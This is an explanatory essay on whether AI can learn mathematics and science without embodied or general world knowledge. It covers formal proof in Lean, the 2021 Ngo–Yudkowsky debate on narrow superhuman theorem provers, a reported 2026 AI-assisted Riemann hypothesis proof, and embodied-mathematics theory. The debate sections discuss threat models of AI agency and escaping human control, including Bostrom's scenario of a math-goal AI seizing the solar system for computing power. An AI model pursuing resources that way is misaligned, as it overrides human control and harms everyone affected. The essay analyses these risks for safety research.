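# Can an AI learn mathematics and science without general, embodied knowledge of the world?

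## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, have proposed an AI that does mathematics or science at least as well as the best people but lacks much of what people have. One version takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof. It has no body, no goals and hardly any information about anything outside mathematics. Another version takes in observations, generates theories to explain them and estimates how probable those theories are. It may hold a great deal of information about the world, but it doesn't try to change it. The idea became prominent in 2021, when two safety researchers argued at length over whether a superhuman theorem prover could stay confined to theorems.

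AI systems already write complex proofs in large numbers. OpenAI has a library of 524 machine-written mathematics projects, and Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, randomly sampled 96 of them, which contained about 36,000 theorems. The dispute is over what else must accompany this ability. The best-known AI systems are general-purpose models, which learn from text, code and often images from nearly every domain. The proposed theorem prover would be a narrow system, with its training and abilities confined to one domain.

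### Four questions

Does mathematical ability need a body, knowledge about the world, agency, or general training data? These are four separate questions, and fairly ordinary examples show how their answers can differ, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

Embodied knowledge is what a creature or machine gains by sensing and moving in the physical world, rather than by reading about it. World knowledge is broader and includes facts and expectations about physical things, people and events, however the learner acquired them. A model that has learned only from text has no embodied knowledge, but it can still know a lot about the world. For example, it can explain that wet soap slips and that a glass knocked off a table will probably break and annoy its owner. However, people with bodies wrote the text. If mathematics does rest on bodily experience, the model may be relying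 on that experience indirectly, and its success in mathematics wouldn't show that the subject can be learned without it.

Agency means selecting actions or outputs because of the outcomes they are expected to bring about. A chess program has some agency but almost no knowledge of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, class such a program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On their account, a language model that has only learned the statistical patterns of human writing is not goal-directed, even though it contains a lot of information about people and things. They add that developers usually give the model goals through further training. They also note that, even without that training, anyone can use the model in a goal-directed way by writing goals into its input, so agency can come from the system around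 a model as well as from the model itself.

General training data is the easiest term to confuse with world knowledge. A billion web pages contain facts about soap and glass, but training on them also gives a system practice in following long arguments and noticing when a step doesn't follow. If general text helps a system prove theorems, the help might come mostly from that practice rather than from the facts. A robot that learned only from its own cameras and motors would have a body and some world knowledge but no general data. A system can also be narrower than the training that produced it. Bengio and colleagues mention distilling a narrow AI from a generalist one, which means training the narrow one to reproduce the generalist's outputs on one kind of task. The narrow AI might owe its skill to general data but retain little of what that data contained.

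### 27 times 18, and a rectangle

The product of 27 and 18 is 486, which can be found by taking 27 × 20 = 540 and subtracting 27 × 2 = 54. The calculation refers to nothing outside arithmetic, and a pocket calculator can do it.

Finding the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres takes the same multiplication, 27 × 18 = 486, but the solver has to know that area requires multiplying the sides. The same two lengths also give a perimeter of 2 × (27 + 18) = 90 metres. The solver also has to keep track of units. Under the rules in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026), every physical quantity has a dimension, multiplying two quantities adds the exponents of their dimensions, and only quantities of the same dimension can be added or compared. Length has exponent 1, so length times length has exponent 2, and the area is in square metres. It can't be compared with the perimeter, even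 though 486 is a larger number than 90. The number also depends on the unit. In centimetres, the sides are 2,700 and 1,800, and the same area is 4,860,000 square centimetres.

The rules for units are algebra, and a program can apply them to symbols without a body or even much knowledge of the world. The word "metre" also connects those symbols to a physical operation. The lecture notes *Topics in Applied Mathematics and Nonlinear Waves* (2019) treat length as a quantity for which equality and addition are physical operations that come before any numbers. Someone lays two rods side by side to see whether they match, or end to end to add them. A system that has only the symbols can do the algebra but lacks these operations. People disagree about whether it therefore misses anything *mathematical*.

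World knowledge matters once the rectangle is a particular thing. Suppose it is a floor to be covered with square boards 2 metres on a side. Each board covers 4 square metres, and 486 divided by 4 is 121.5, so 122 boards are enough if the fitter can saw a board in half and use both halves. If sawing spoils one half, the floor needs 117 whole boards plus 9 more to supply the half-boards along one edge, or 126 in total. Choosing between 122 and 126 requires knowing whether both halves of a sawn board are usable, which can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

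Mathematics educators have studied this trap for decades. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual account, in which a pupil first builds a "situation model" of what the text describes and then turns it into a mathematical model. For example, four 2.5-litre containers of water fill ten 1-litre bottles, but four 2.5-metre planks yield only eight 1-metre planks, because the leftovers don't join up. The team tested five OpenAI models, all well behind today's, on 287 word problems. o3 solved every standard problem on all five tries. On classic problems where the setting matters or makes no sense, the best model, GPT-5, gave acceptable answers 80% of the time.

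The team's conclusion that language models do not make sense of word problems seems too strong. When a problem's setting changed the answer, o3 took the setting into account in 85% of its replies, so a system with no body could draw on a good deal of world knowledge. The models did worse on absurd questions, where they often computed an answer from whatever numbers they had. Children do this too, so having a body does not always prevent the mistake. In a 1980 study that Strohmaier and colleagues cite, 78% of first- and second-graders worked out a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board.

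### Kinds of competence

"Doing mathematics" covers several abilities that may have quite different requirements. Calculating means carrying out a known procedure. Proving a given statement means finding a chain of valid steps that leads to it, usually without a procedure for choosing the next step. Choosing what to prove is a separate skill, which many mathematicians would rank higher. Science also involves forming hypotheses, which are guesses about the world that observations could refute, and designing experiments to tell rival hypotheses apart.

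A narrow system looks most plausible for proving a given theorem, because of formal proof. A formal proof is written so that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. The proof assistant that matters most here is Lean. Aryal gives a small example, a proof that for whole numbers, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first derives a ≤ c from the two assumptions, then uses the fact that any number that is at most c is also at most c + 1. Lean translates these lines into a fully explicit proof, and a small trusted part of the program, the kernel, checks that proof against a fixed set of logical rules. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that the checking itself has nothing to do with AI. It works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and it requires no information about the world.

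According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), Lean's kernel does not verify that the formal statement matches the informal claim behind it, or that the statement is worth proving. It also does not catch extra assumptions. If someone carelessly adds the assumption that c is less than itself, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof. People still have to check that the statement is the intended one, and *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also leaves it to them to judge whether a result is significant.

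Correct proofs can also be oddly structured. Aryal found that 40% of the proofs in his OpenAI sample were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean. Picking a useful intermediate claim is a small version of choosing what to prove. That choice could rest partly on mathematical criteria, such as how many other proofs a result would shorten, but it also depends partly on knowledge of the world, such as what other people care about or what an engineer needs.

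It is harder to say whether mathematics and science require agency. Multiplying large numbers requires no reasoning about consequences, as the essay *a case for ai alignment being difficult* observes, and nobody judges a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem by its effects on the world. But the essay adds that reasoning about consequences can apply to thinking itself. A prover that tries a lemma because it will probably bring the goal closer is selecting an output for its expected outcome, which is agency by the definition above, even though the outcome lies wholly inside the proof. Perhaps the deepest disagreement in the debate is over how readily this limited agency develops into the kind that pursues outcomes in the world. Experiments raise a similar difficulty, since a scientist picks an experiment for the information it should produce. Bengio and colleagues hold that neither good hypotheses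 nor good experiments require human-like agency.

### How the systems learn

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in the stages that *Controllable AI* (2026) describes.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict a huge, generic body of data and acquires most of its general capabilities by doing so. If "27 × 18 =" appears in the data, training adjusts the parameters to make "486" a more likely continuation. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The model might see worked solutions, with 540 and 54 written out and subtracted, and learn to produce similar ones.

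In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it tries the multiplication eight times and gets 486 in three of them. Training makes those three outputs more likely. It adjusts the parameters θ to maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over outputs x that the model produces. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. Formal proof is very well suited to automatic checking, because the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

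Models normally get their general data during pretraining, so the cleanest test of whether mathematics needs such data is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures any drop in performance. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether they see general text, and compare their proofs. Reinforcement learning is more relevant to questions about agency, because it rewards a model for what its outputs achieve.

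Transfer is the effect of training in one domain on ability in another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measure it with an index. They divide a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain on mathematics and multiply by 100. If training raises mathematics scores by 50% and other scores by 10%, the index is 20. If the other scores fall instead, the index is negative. A narrow system with strong positive transfer would soon have broader abilities.

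### Why the answers matter for safety

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence (which includes knowledge), "affordances" (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness to escape human control in the ways they fear. They claim that removing any one of the three removes most of the danger. The ignorant theorem prover is an attempt to reduce the knowledge. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps broad knowledge but removes the goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases this proposal on a distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent.

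The two plans depend on different assumptions. If no system can learn deep mathematics without also learning a lot about people and machines, the ignorant theorem prover can't exist, but Scientist AI is unaffected. If solving hard problems of any kind brings the wider sort of agency with it, both plans are at risk, and an AI good enough for research mathematics would have the dangers its designers had hoped to avoid.

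## Whether a superhuman theorem prover could stay narrow: Ngo and Yudkowsky

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, debated the theorem prover with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety organisation that hosted the discussion. They talked in a chat channel on 5 September 2021 and again three days later. Ngo thought people might build an AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much less agentic. He started with theorem proving because it seemed a clearer case than science.

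Yudkowsky later asked anyone summarising the exchange not to present one of his points as the main one, since he chooses his points according to where the other person gets stuck. He thinks a narrow superhuman prover is possible, and repeatedly corrected people who read him as saying otherwise. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His claims are about what the first workable training methods would produce by default. So the dispute is over whether a system trained by ordinary methods until it beats every human mathematician would be able to do only mathematics.

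### Ngo's prover

Ngo imagined training the prover with a setter and a solver. In such a scheme, one model poses problems and another tries to solve them. The setter is rewarded for posing problems that the solver can't yet solve reliably, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. If a proof assistant checks the proofs, the loop can run indefinitely without any facts about people or physical objects. Ngo's intuition was that the solver could far surpass human level and still have no goals about anything outside mathematics.

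One reason for this was that such training differs from human evolution. Our ancestors had to move around and stay alive, and their survival didn't depend on proofs. Ngo thought people want power largely because seeking it resembles behavior that evolution selected for, such as taking over a tribe. Natural selection did very little to adapt human brains to science, so he inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Human history fits this reasonably well, since people had spread over the whole planet long before anyone could state the hardest problems in number theory.

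Ngo added that children inherit almost none of what their parents learned through their genes, so each child must learn about the world afresh, and evolution therefore favoured brains that learn new things well. He called this limit on inheritance the genomic bottleneck. A neural network has no such bottleneck, because its parameters retain what it has learned from one training step to the next, so it can keep a specialised trick for as long as the trick works. Yudkowsky accepted this, and later listed the lack of a bottleneck among the conditions under which a prover might stay narrow for longer.

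Ngo also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could reason. His reason for optimism has held up only partly. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to get the best reasoning, although they still apply it after pretraining on text.

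Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument three weeks later in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written statement by Ngo with comments by Yudkowsky. Ngo pointed to AI's record. People had expected chess to require something close to general intelligence, but a program with no other use beat the best players. Much the same then happened with Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein structure prediction. He expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems and programming.

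The record supports him, but games may be a poor guide to mathematics. Formal proofs can be scored as exactly as chess games. However, a prover can invent new definitions and then reason about whatever they describe, while a chess program can't invent new pieces. Skill at inventing and reasoning about definitions might be much more general than skill at chess.

### Handaxes and red cars

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimates had a predictable bias. Humans have a visual cortex, but no part of the brain evolved for designing cars or proving theorems. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that their ancestors needed for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other people. He argued that somebody who didn't know in detail how this reuse works would imagine the abilities as more separate than they are. Knowing the details would make it seem more plausible that the reuse could also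 run in the opposite direction, so that a system trained on proofs would become able to make tools and manipulate people.

In the second session Yudkowsky described how training might produce this overlap. A hard problem contains many subproblems. Training could find a separate solution for each, or a few patterns that fit together and work on all of them. He expected many kinds of search to find the shared patterns first, because there are fewer of them to find. And there is no particular reason for patterns that solve a great variety of subproblems to fail on problems outside the training data.

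Yudkowsky compared this to driving. A system that learns to drive using only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Its makers could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He agreed that someone could in principle build a driver that was hopeless with blue cars, but he didn't expect training to produce that driver first.

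The comparison clarifies the claim but gives it little support. Everyone agrees that paint is irrelevant to driving, but Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether subject matter is relevant to reasoning. Games also provide examples against the claim. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, but a network trained only on chess can't play Go, even though both games involve looking ahead on a board against an opponent.

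Ngo suggested measuring the danger by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs molecular machines would gain from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at its job. For a prover, that extra reward looks close to zero. Yudkowsky answered that our ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power stations either, but the genes that helped them with handaxes and scheming later turned out to be enough for nuclear power. Ngo replied that this happened because of the genomic bottleneck, which forces every generation to learn afresh. They left the point there, though much of the disagreement depends on whether training gives a system only the abilities that earn reward, or also whatever else the same machinery can do.

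### Could humans have done it any other way?

The handaxe argument starts from the fact that humans do mathematics with mental machinery that evolved for other purposes. A reader commenting on the exchange asked whether anyone could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected for proving theorems, so it never built specialized machinery for it, and any creature with that history has to use the abilities it already has.

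Humans prove theorems with the same machinery they use for handling tools and dealing with each other, but this is only weak evidence that proving theorems requires that machinery. Humans would use it even if a purpose-built system could manage without it, because they have nothing else. The observation is about equally likely whether or not the machinery is required, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's odds between the two. It does show that at least one kind of mind can use the same parts for theorems as for tools and people.

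People calculate and play chess with brains that evolved for other purposes, yet a pocket calculator can multiply 27 by 18 and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without either being close to understanding people. This is a reason to be careful about inferring that a theorem prover would be close to understanding people just because humans use the same brain for both. Proof may be different because it is much more varied than calculation or chess, but then the argument depends on that variety rather than on how humans do proofs.

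Yudkowsky's second piece of human evidence was the mathematician John von Neumann, who formed political opinions rather than putting all his intelligence into mathematics and science. Von Neumann also helped develop the theory of utility functions, which describe consistent preferences as numbers. This example has the same weakness as the handaxes. Von Neumann had a human brain and a human life, and he would probably have had political opinions even if mathematics had no connection with them.

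Chimpanzees may be more informative. Ngo argued in his September statement that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and the two lines split too recently, for humans to have acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributed the gap mainly to small adaptations and to culture, which directed an existing general intelligence toward useful skills. If he's right, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but still can't apply it to mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that such intelligence readily extends to any task. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, wasn't persuaded that this carries over to AI. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it might well have more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do.

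Neither man could say how the human abilities work, and Ngo noted that this ignorance causes errors in both directions. When people don't know the mechanisms behind several abilities, they tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example that supports Ngo's side. Someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain areas for sight and hearing would be much too ready to assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

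### The shallow mind

Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman theorem prover might stay narrow. He described a hypothetical "shallow mind" that proves the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. It would learn a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns by playing against itself, but would never understand mathematics as abstractly as humans do. It would make up for that with wide memory and deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

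Such a system would combine a neural network, which suggests steps that have worked at similar points in other proofs, with a search program, which tries the suggestions and drops branches that look hopeless until the proof is complete. Yudkowsky compared the search part to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from self-play. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 30 possible moves at each. There are then 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, too many for any computer to try. If the network can narrow each choice to two moves, there are 2²⁰, or roughly a million, and a laptop could try them all. A better network therefore allows much longer proofs for the same amount of searching, and the system doesn't need to know why a step works.

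He thought it was plausibly much easier to build a superhuman prover that isn't agentic than to build other superhuman systems safely, because the search part might be powerful enough without being reflective, meaning without reasoning about itself. He also thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it reached roughly the general ability of an unremarkable person, but he was more worried about one that reached Einstein's level.

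Both Ngo and Yudkowsky allowed for a superhuman prover without goals in the world. But Ngo had a stronger claim in mind, about a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky conceded the point only for a prover that works without deep understanding.

Telling the two kinds of prover apart is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky suggested giving the system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. He would have liked to predict that a future GPT-4 could multiply 27 by 18 but not find the area of the 27-by-18 rectangle. But Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had already shown that the two abilities were close together.

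Ngo doubted that there is a sharp line between memorisation and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction and working out some parts from others, so one shades gradually into the other. He admitted that he had come round to this view only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky replied that even if the continuum is real, GPT-like systems could still get stuck partway along it, as earlier designs had.

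Ngo said that a system develops a model of the world when its patterns are *drawn from the real world*. By the same reasoning, though he didn't spell this out, a prover at the narrow end of his continuum, whose patterns come only from proofs, should develop a model of mathematics. But if the prover starts out as a language model, its patterns come from text on many subjects, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to be narrow.

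### Subgoals and agency

Ngo thought mathematics relied much more on pattern recognition than running a company does. A chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and the ability to act coherently for years. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is very much about goals, because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

He's right about that, and a machine prover that picks lemmas for their usefulness has the same limited kind of agency. But it doesn't follow that the prover is close to wanting things in the world. A search consists of a set of positions, the allowed moves and a way of scoring the results. For a formal prover, positions are unfinished proofs, moves are lines of Lean, and a finished proof gets the top score. The search would never include bribing a referee or buying more computers, however much it improved, because neither is a line of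 Lean.

The danger returns if the theorem prover can also act on the world. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it do so. Its goal is purely mathematical. It is dangerous because it knows about the solar system and can act on it, which lets it pursue more computing power in ways that an equally agentic AI without that knowledge could not.

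Ngo had offered a similar defence, proposing a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and never carries out its plans. Yudkowsky made the good point that if someone describes the actual world to this planner as its next hypothetical, its plans are as dangerous as any other planner's. Turning it into a planner for the real world might take a single line of code outside the system.

A theorem prover seems further away than that. Before anyone could use it to plan in the world, they would have to write the relevant part of the world as a formal statement, including all the facts about people and machines that the prover lacks. Nobody knows how to do this for most of the world. Software is an important exception, because a program is already a formal object and "some input makes this program crash" can be stated as a theorem. So even a prover with no knowledge of computers could be a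 capable tool for attacking them, though a person would have to choose the target.

Yudkowsky also saw a connection between good mathematics and goals that doesn't depend on lemmas. In arithmetic, if every step of a long chain of reasoning obeys a local rule, the conclusion is still true and still about numbers. He thought something similar happens in effective action. An agent that trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Training that removes mistakes like this makes the agent's choices more consistent with each other, until it behaves as if it were consistently pursuing a goal.

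Consistency in arithmetic does resemble consistency in trade, but learning the first probably wouldn't make a theorem prover ambitious. To be consistent in arithmetic, a prover must not assert that a number is both odd and even. To trade apples consistently, it would first need preferences about apples, and practice at avoiding contradictions doesn't create any. In formal proof, the system doesn't even need to be consistent by itself, because Lean rejects the steps that don't follow.

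### What each view predicts

Neither man drew up predictions for provers in particular, but their views lead to different ones.

If Ngo is right, training on mathematics alone should be enough to reach superhuman level, and abilities that the training never rewards should mostly not appear. If Yudkowsky is right, a system trained only on mathematics should begin to acquire wider abilities once it is good enough, whether or not anyone wants them. His view also suggests that a system with broad training should learn mathematics faster than one without, since it would already have some of the machinery it needs. That result would be only weak evidence against Ngo, because he said that a mathematics-only prover could become very good, not that this would be the most efficient approach.

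Ngo and Yudkowsky differ most plainly over transfer. If proving theorems uses the same machinery as other abilities, more training on mathematics should improve those abilities too, and the improvement should grow as the system gets better. Ngo would expect little transfer to abilities like planning or persuasion, though perhaps some to other sciences. An ordinary test can't settle this for a prover that knows no English, because it would fail every question whatever its latent abilities. Yudkowsky claimed that the wider abilities would be only a few alterations away, so a fairer test would train the finished prover and a fresh network of the same size on some unrelated task and compare how many examples each needed. If the prover needed far fewer, that would be good evidence for shared machinery.

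The form of a system's proofs can suggest how deeply it understands mathematics. A shallow mind should write long proofs with many separate cases and few reusable intermediate results, while a system with deep understanding should find new definitions and lemmas that shorten other proofs too. The OpenAI proofs that Aryal sampled are slight evidence of a shallow mind, because intermediate claims increased proof size more often in them than in human-written proofs. But Ngo's deep, narrow prover and a deep prover with general abilities might write identical proofs, so elegant proofs can be evidence of depth without showing whether a system is narrow.

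### After the Riemann hypothesis

Both men had mentioned a harder test, proving the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving it before the world ends, but he considered designing molecular machines a different order of problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

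*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as calling the problem the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. This is compatible with what he said in 2021, when he called the proof survivable but did not say it would be reassuring. He now warns that the *methods* should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. This differs from the handaxe argument because the developers, rather than the prover, would apply the methods to other fields. They could build a prover that knows only mathematics and then use the same methods to build something else, so his warning would stand even if Ngo were completely right about the prover.

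Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, interprets the event in nearly the opposite way. He argues that superhuman research has arrived before broad real-world autonomy, an order that is lucky for safety and close to what Ngo expected. But he also says that people can leave Claude working unsupervised on a computer for weeks, which is already a lot of autonomy, and a commenter on his post asked how this differs from the kind he says has not arrived. Williams, more tentatively, suggests that the intelligence behind the proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and code, leaving models that can solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

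The proof is seriously limited as a test of the original dispute, because Claude is a general-purpose model and its success can't show that a prover could reach this level without general data. Claude also didn't work alone. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he and Claude combined two ideas from a simplified problem at his direction, and that he found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

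The form of the proof has features of both kinds of mind, and is much what one might expect wide memory and deep search to produce. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the Lean version through, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

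But Alpöge also describes a central idea in the proof. An older argument, due to Stepanov, proves a relative of the hypothesis by counting certain zeros several times, and nobody had a good way to do the same with whole numbers. The new proof imitates the repeated counting with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed making the chain about √X steps long for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. He also expects people to simplify the proof massively, perhaps very soon. If they find a short argument inside the 17 million lines, the shallow mind will be a poor description of what Claude did, but if most of the length is necessary, Yudkowsky's guess about how a machine might prove a great theorem will look rather good.

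## The view that mathematics grows out of bodily experience

Yudkowsky thought that people prove theorems by reusing abilities that evolved for other work. The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez had already made a stronger claim in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), that mathematical ideas themselves come from bodily experience, such as gathering objects, filling containers and walking along a path. If they are right, and if the ideas can't be separated from that experience, a system with no embodied knowledge would either fail at mathematics or depend on people who have such knowledge.

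Their theory relies on what they call conceptual metaphor, a mental mapping from a familiar domain, the source, to a less familiar one, the target, which lets someone reason about the target as they would about the source. For instance, people describe friends as close and personalities as warm. Winter and Yoshimi (2020), in *Metaphor and the Philosophical Implications of Embodied Mathematics*, cite experiments suggesting that people also think about intimacy and character partly in terms of distance and temperature.

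*Embodied Mathematics and Education* (2005) explains that Lakoff and Núñez also thought people are born with some arithmetic. It is limited to tiny numbers, as when people see at a glance that there are three objects. Metaphor has to extend it to larger numbers, such as 486.

### Arithmetic as collecting objects

Suppose someone has piles of stones. In the book's first metaphor for arithmetic, the mapping goes roughly like this:

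| Handling stones | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| A pile of a certain size | A number |
| A bigger pile | A greater number |
| The smallest pile, a single stone | One |
| Putting two piles together | Addition |
| Taking a smaller pile out of a larger one | Subtraction |

Several laws of arithmetic follow from facts about stones. Tipping three stones onto five leaves the same pile as tipping five onto three, so 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. With three piles, it doesn't matter which two go together first, so (3 + 5) + 2 = 3 + (5 + 2). Multiplication is pooling several piles of the same size. Three rows of five stones are also five columns of three, so 3 × 5 = 5 × 3. The shortcut for 27 × 18 also works with stones. Removing two columns from 27 rows of 20 leaves 540 − 54 = 486 stones.

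Nobody has checked these laws on piles of every size. The metaphor makes them plausible for large numbers because a pile of a million stones seems to be the same sort of thing as a pile of five. The metaphor also depends on picking the right objects. One raindrop added to another makes one bigger raindrop, yet nobody concludes that 1 + 1 = 1. People learn arithmetic from stones rather than raindrops because stones stay separate, which suggests that people have some idea of number before they choose the example. Lakoff and Núñez can answer that people use their inborn arithmetic of tiny numbers to make that choice.

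### Where the stones run out

Taking five stones from five leaves no pile at all, so zero isn't a number in quite the way five is. Lakoff and Núñez therefore add a metaphor in which having no stones counts as having an empty collection. Nobody can hold a pile of −2 stones, so for negative numbers Lakoff and Núñez use a different source, motion along a path. Numbers are places on the path, and zero is where the walk starts. Addition is walking to the right and subtraction is walking to the left, so 3 − 5 ends two steps to the left of the start. The other two sources for arithmetic are building objects out of parts and lengthening or shortening a measuring stick. Lakoff and Núñez call all four "grounding metaphors" because each leads directly from physical experience to arithmetic.

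A path alone doesn't explain why (−1) × (−1) = 1. The book adds the idea that multiplying by −1 rotates a number half a circle around zero, so doing it twice brings the number back. But the result can also be proved without a picture. Since 1 + (−1) = 0, multiplying both sides by −1 gives −1 + (−1) × (−1) = 0, so (−1) × (−1) must be 1. The half-turn illustrates the result well, but the result follows just from keeping the rules that people already accepted for positive numbers.

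Infinity is a difficult case for the theory because nobody has experienced an infinite amount of anything. Winter and Yoshimi explain the book's solution with the example of writing thank-you cards, a repeated process that has a last card and a finished state. Counting is also a repeated process, but it has no last step. A metaphor carries the finished state over to the endless process, and the result is a completed infinity, such as the set of all whole numbers. According to Pogonowski, Lakoff and Núñez proposed that this one metaphor produces every completed infinity in mathematics, including infinite sets and the limits of infinite series.

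Experience with finite piles can mislead people about infinite sets. Removing half the stones from a pile always leaves fewer. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves the even numbers, but 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, with none left over on either side, so by the standard definition the two sets are the same size. Mathematicians had to choose between the rule that sets are the same size if their members pair off exactly and the rule that removing members makes a set smaller. Both rules hold for stones. Winter and Yoshimi mention that people tend to assume that infinity is less than infinity plus one, which is what experience with stones would lead them to expect.

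Most of mathematics is further still from the body. The book accounts for it with "linking metaphors", which connect one part of mathematics to another. In one of them, 7 + 5 becomes the union of a class of seven things and a class of five. The union has 12 members only if the classes have none in common, a condition that two separate piles of stones always meet. A long enough chain of these metaphors is supposed to connect any mathematical concept to something people do with their bodies.

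### Two other accounts of number

Other researchers give the body a smaller role. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argued that evolution gave people and many animals an approximate number sense, which in humans depends on parts of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke describes several inborn "core systems", including one for approximate number and one that tracks up to about three or four separate objects. On her account, children reach exact numbers such as seven by combining these systems with the help of language. Lakoff and Núñez drew on Dehaene's work themselves, so the two sides disagree mostly about how people get beyond their inborn abilities.

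Núñez later put more weight on culture. In a 2017 article he argued that infants and animals can compare quantities but don't have *numbers*, which are exact and symbolic and which people acquire only where a culture teaches them. The Yupno of Papua New Guinea have exact number words, but when Núñez and two colleagues asked unschooled Yupno adults in an earlier study to place numbers along a line, the adults used only its two ends. So someone can count without thinking of numbers as evenly spaced places on a path.

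Neither of these accounts requires a machine to collect physical objects, but they differ on what it does need. If understanding exact numbers depends on evolved systems, a machine needs some substitute, which its designers might build in or it might acquire in training. If it is mainly a matter of learning a culture's symbols, a language model is unusually well placed, since it learns from far more of them than anyone could read.

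### Whether the origin stays necessary

Many mathematicians could accept that mathematics grew out of experience with stones and paths and still deny that a theorem prover needs that experience. The origin of an idea doesn't determine what is required to use it later. Geometry may well have begun with measuring land, but people prove Pythagoras's theorem without measuring any land.

Winter and Yoshimi make this objection more precise by separating two claims. Metaphors might be *constitutive* of mathematical concepts, so that the concepts couldn't exist without them, or only *conducive*, making the concepts easier to learn and use. Lakoff and Núñez hold the first view. Winter and Yoshimi conclude that the evidence supports the second and leaves the first undecided.

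The grounding metaphors themselves seem to me to favour the weaker claim.

Collecting stones, building objects, laying measuring sticks end to end and moving along a path all follow the same laws of addition, so no single one of them can be necessary for those laws. A learner might pick up the structure they share without using any of them. Lean's whole numbers consist of little more than that structure. They are defined by zero and a rule that gives every number a next one. Adding b to a means starting at a and taking the next number b times. The proof that a + b = b + a shows that the law holds for zero and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

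A defender of the bodily view could reply that the people who wrote this definition were thinking of counting, and that Lean only checks what follows from it. That is fair, and it suggests that the view is most plausible for inventing concepts, where a mathematician may choose a definition because it fits a picture. The view looks weak for checking a proof or proving a given statement.

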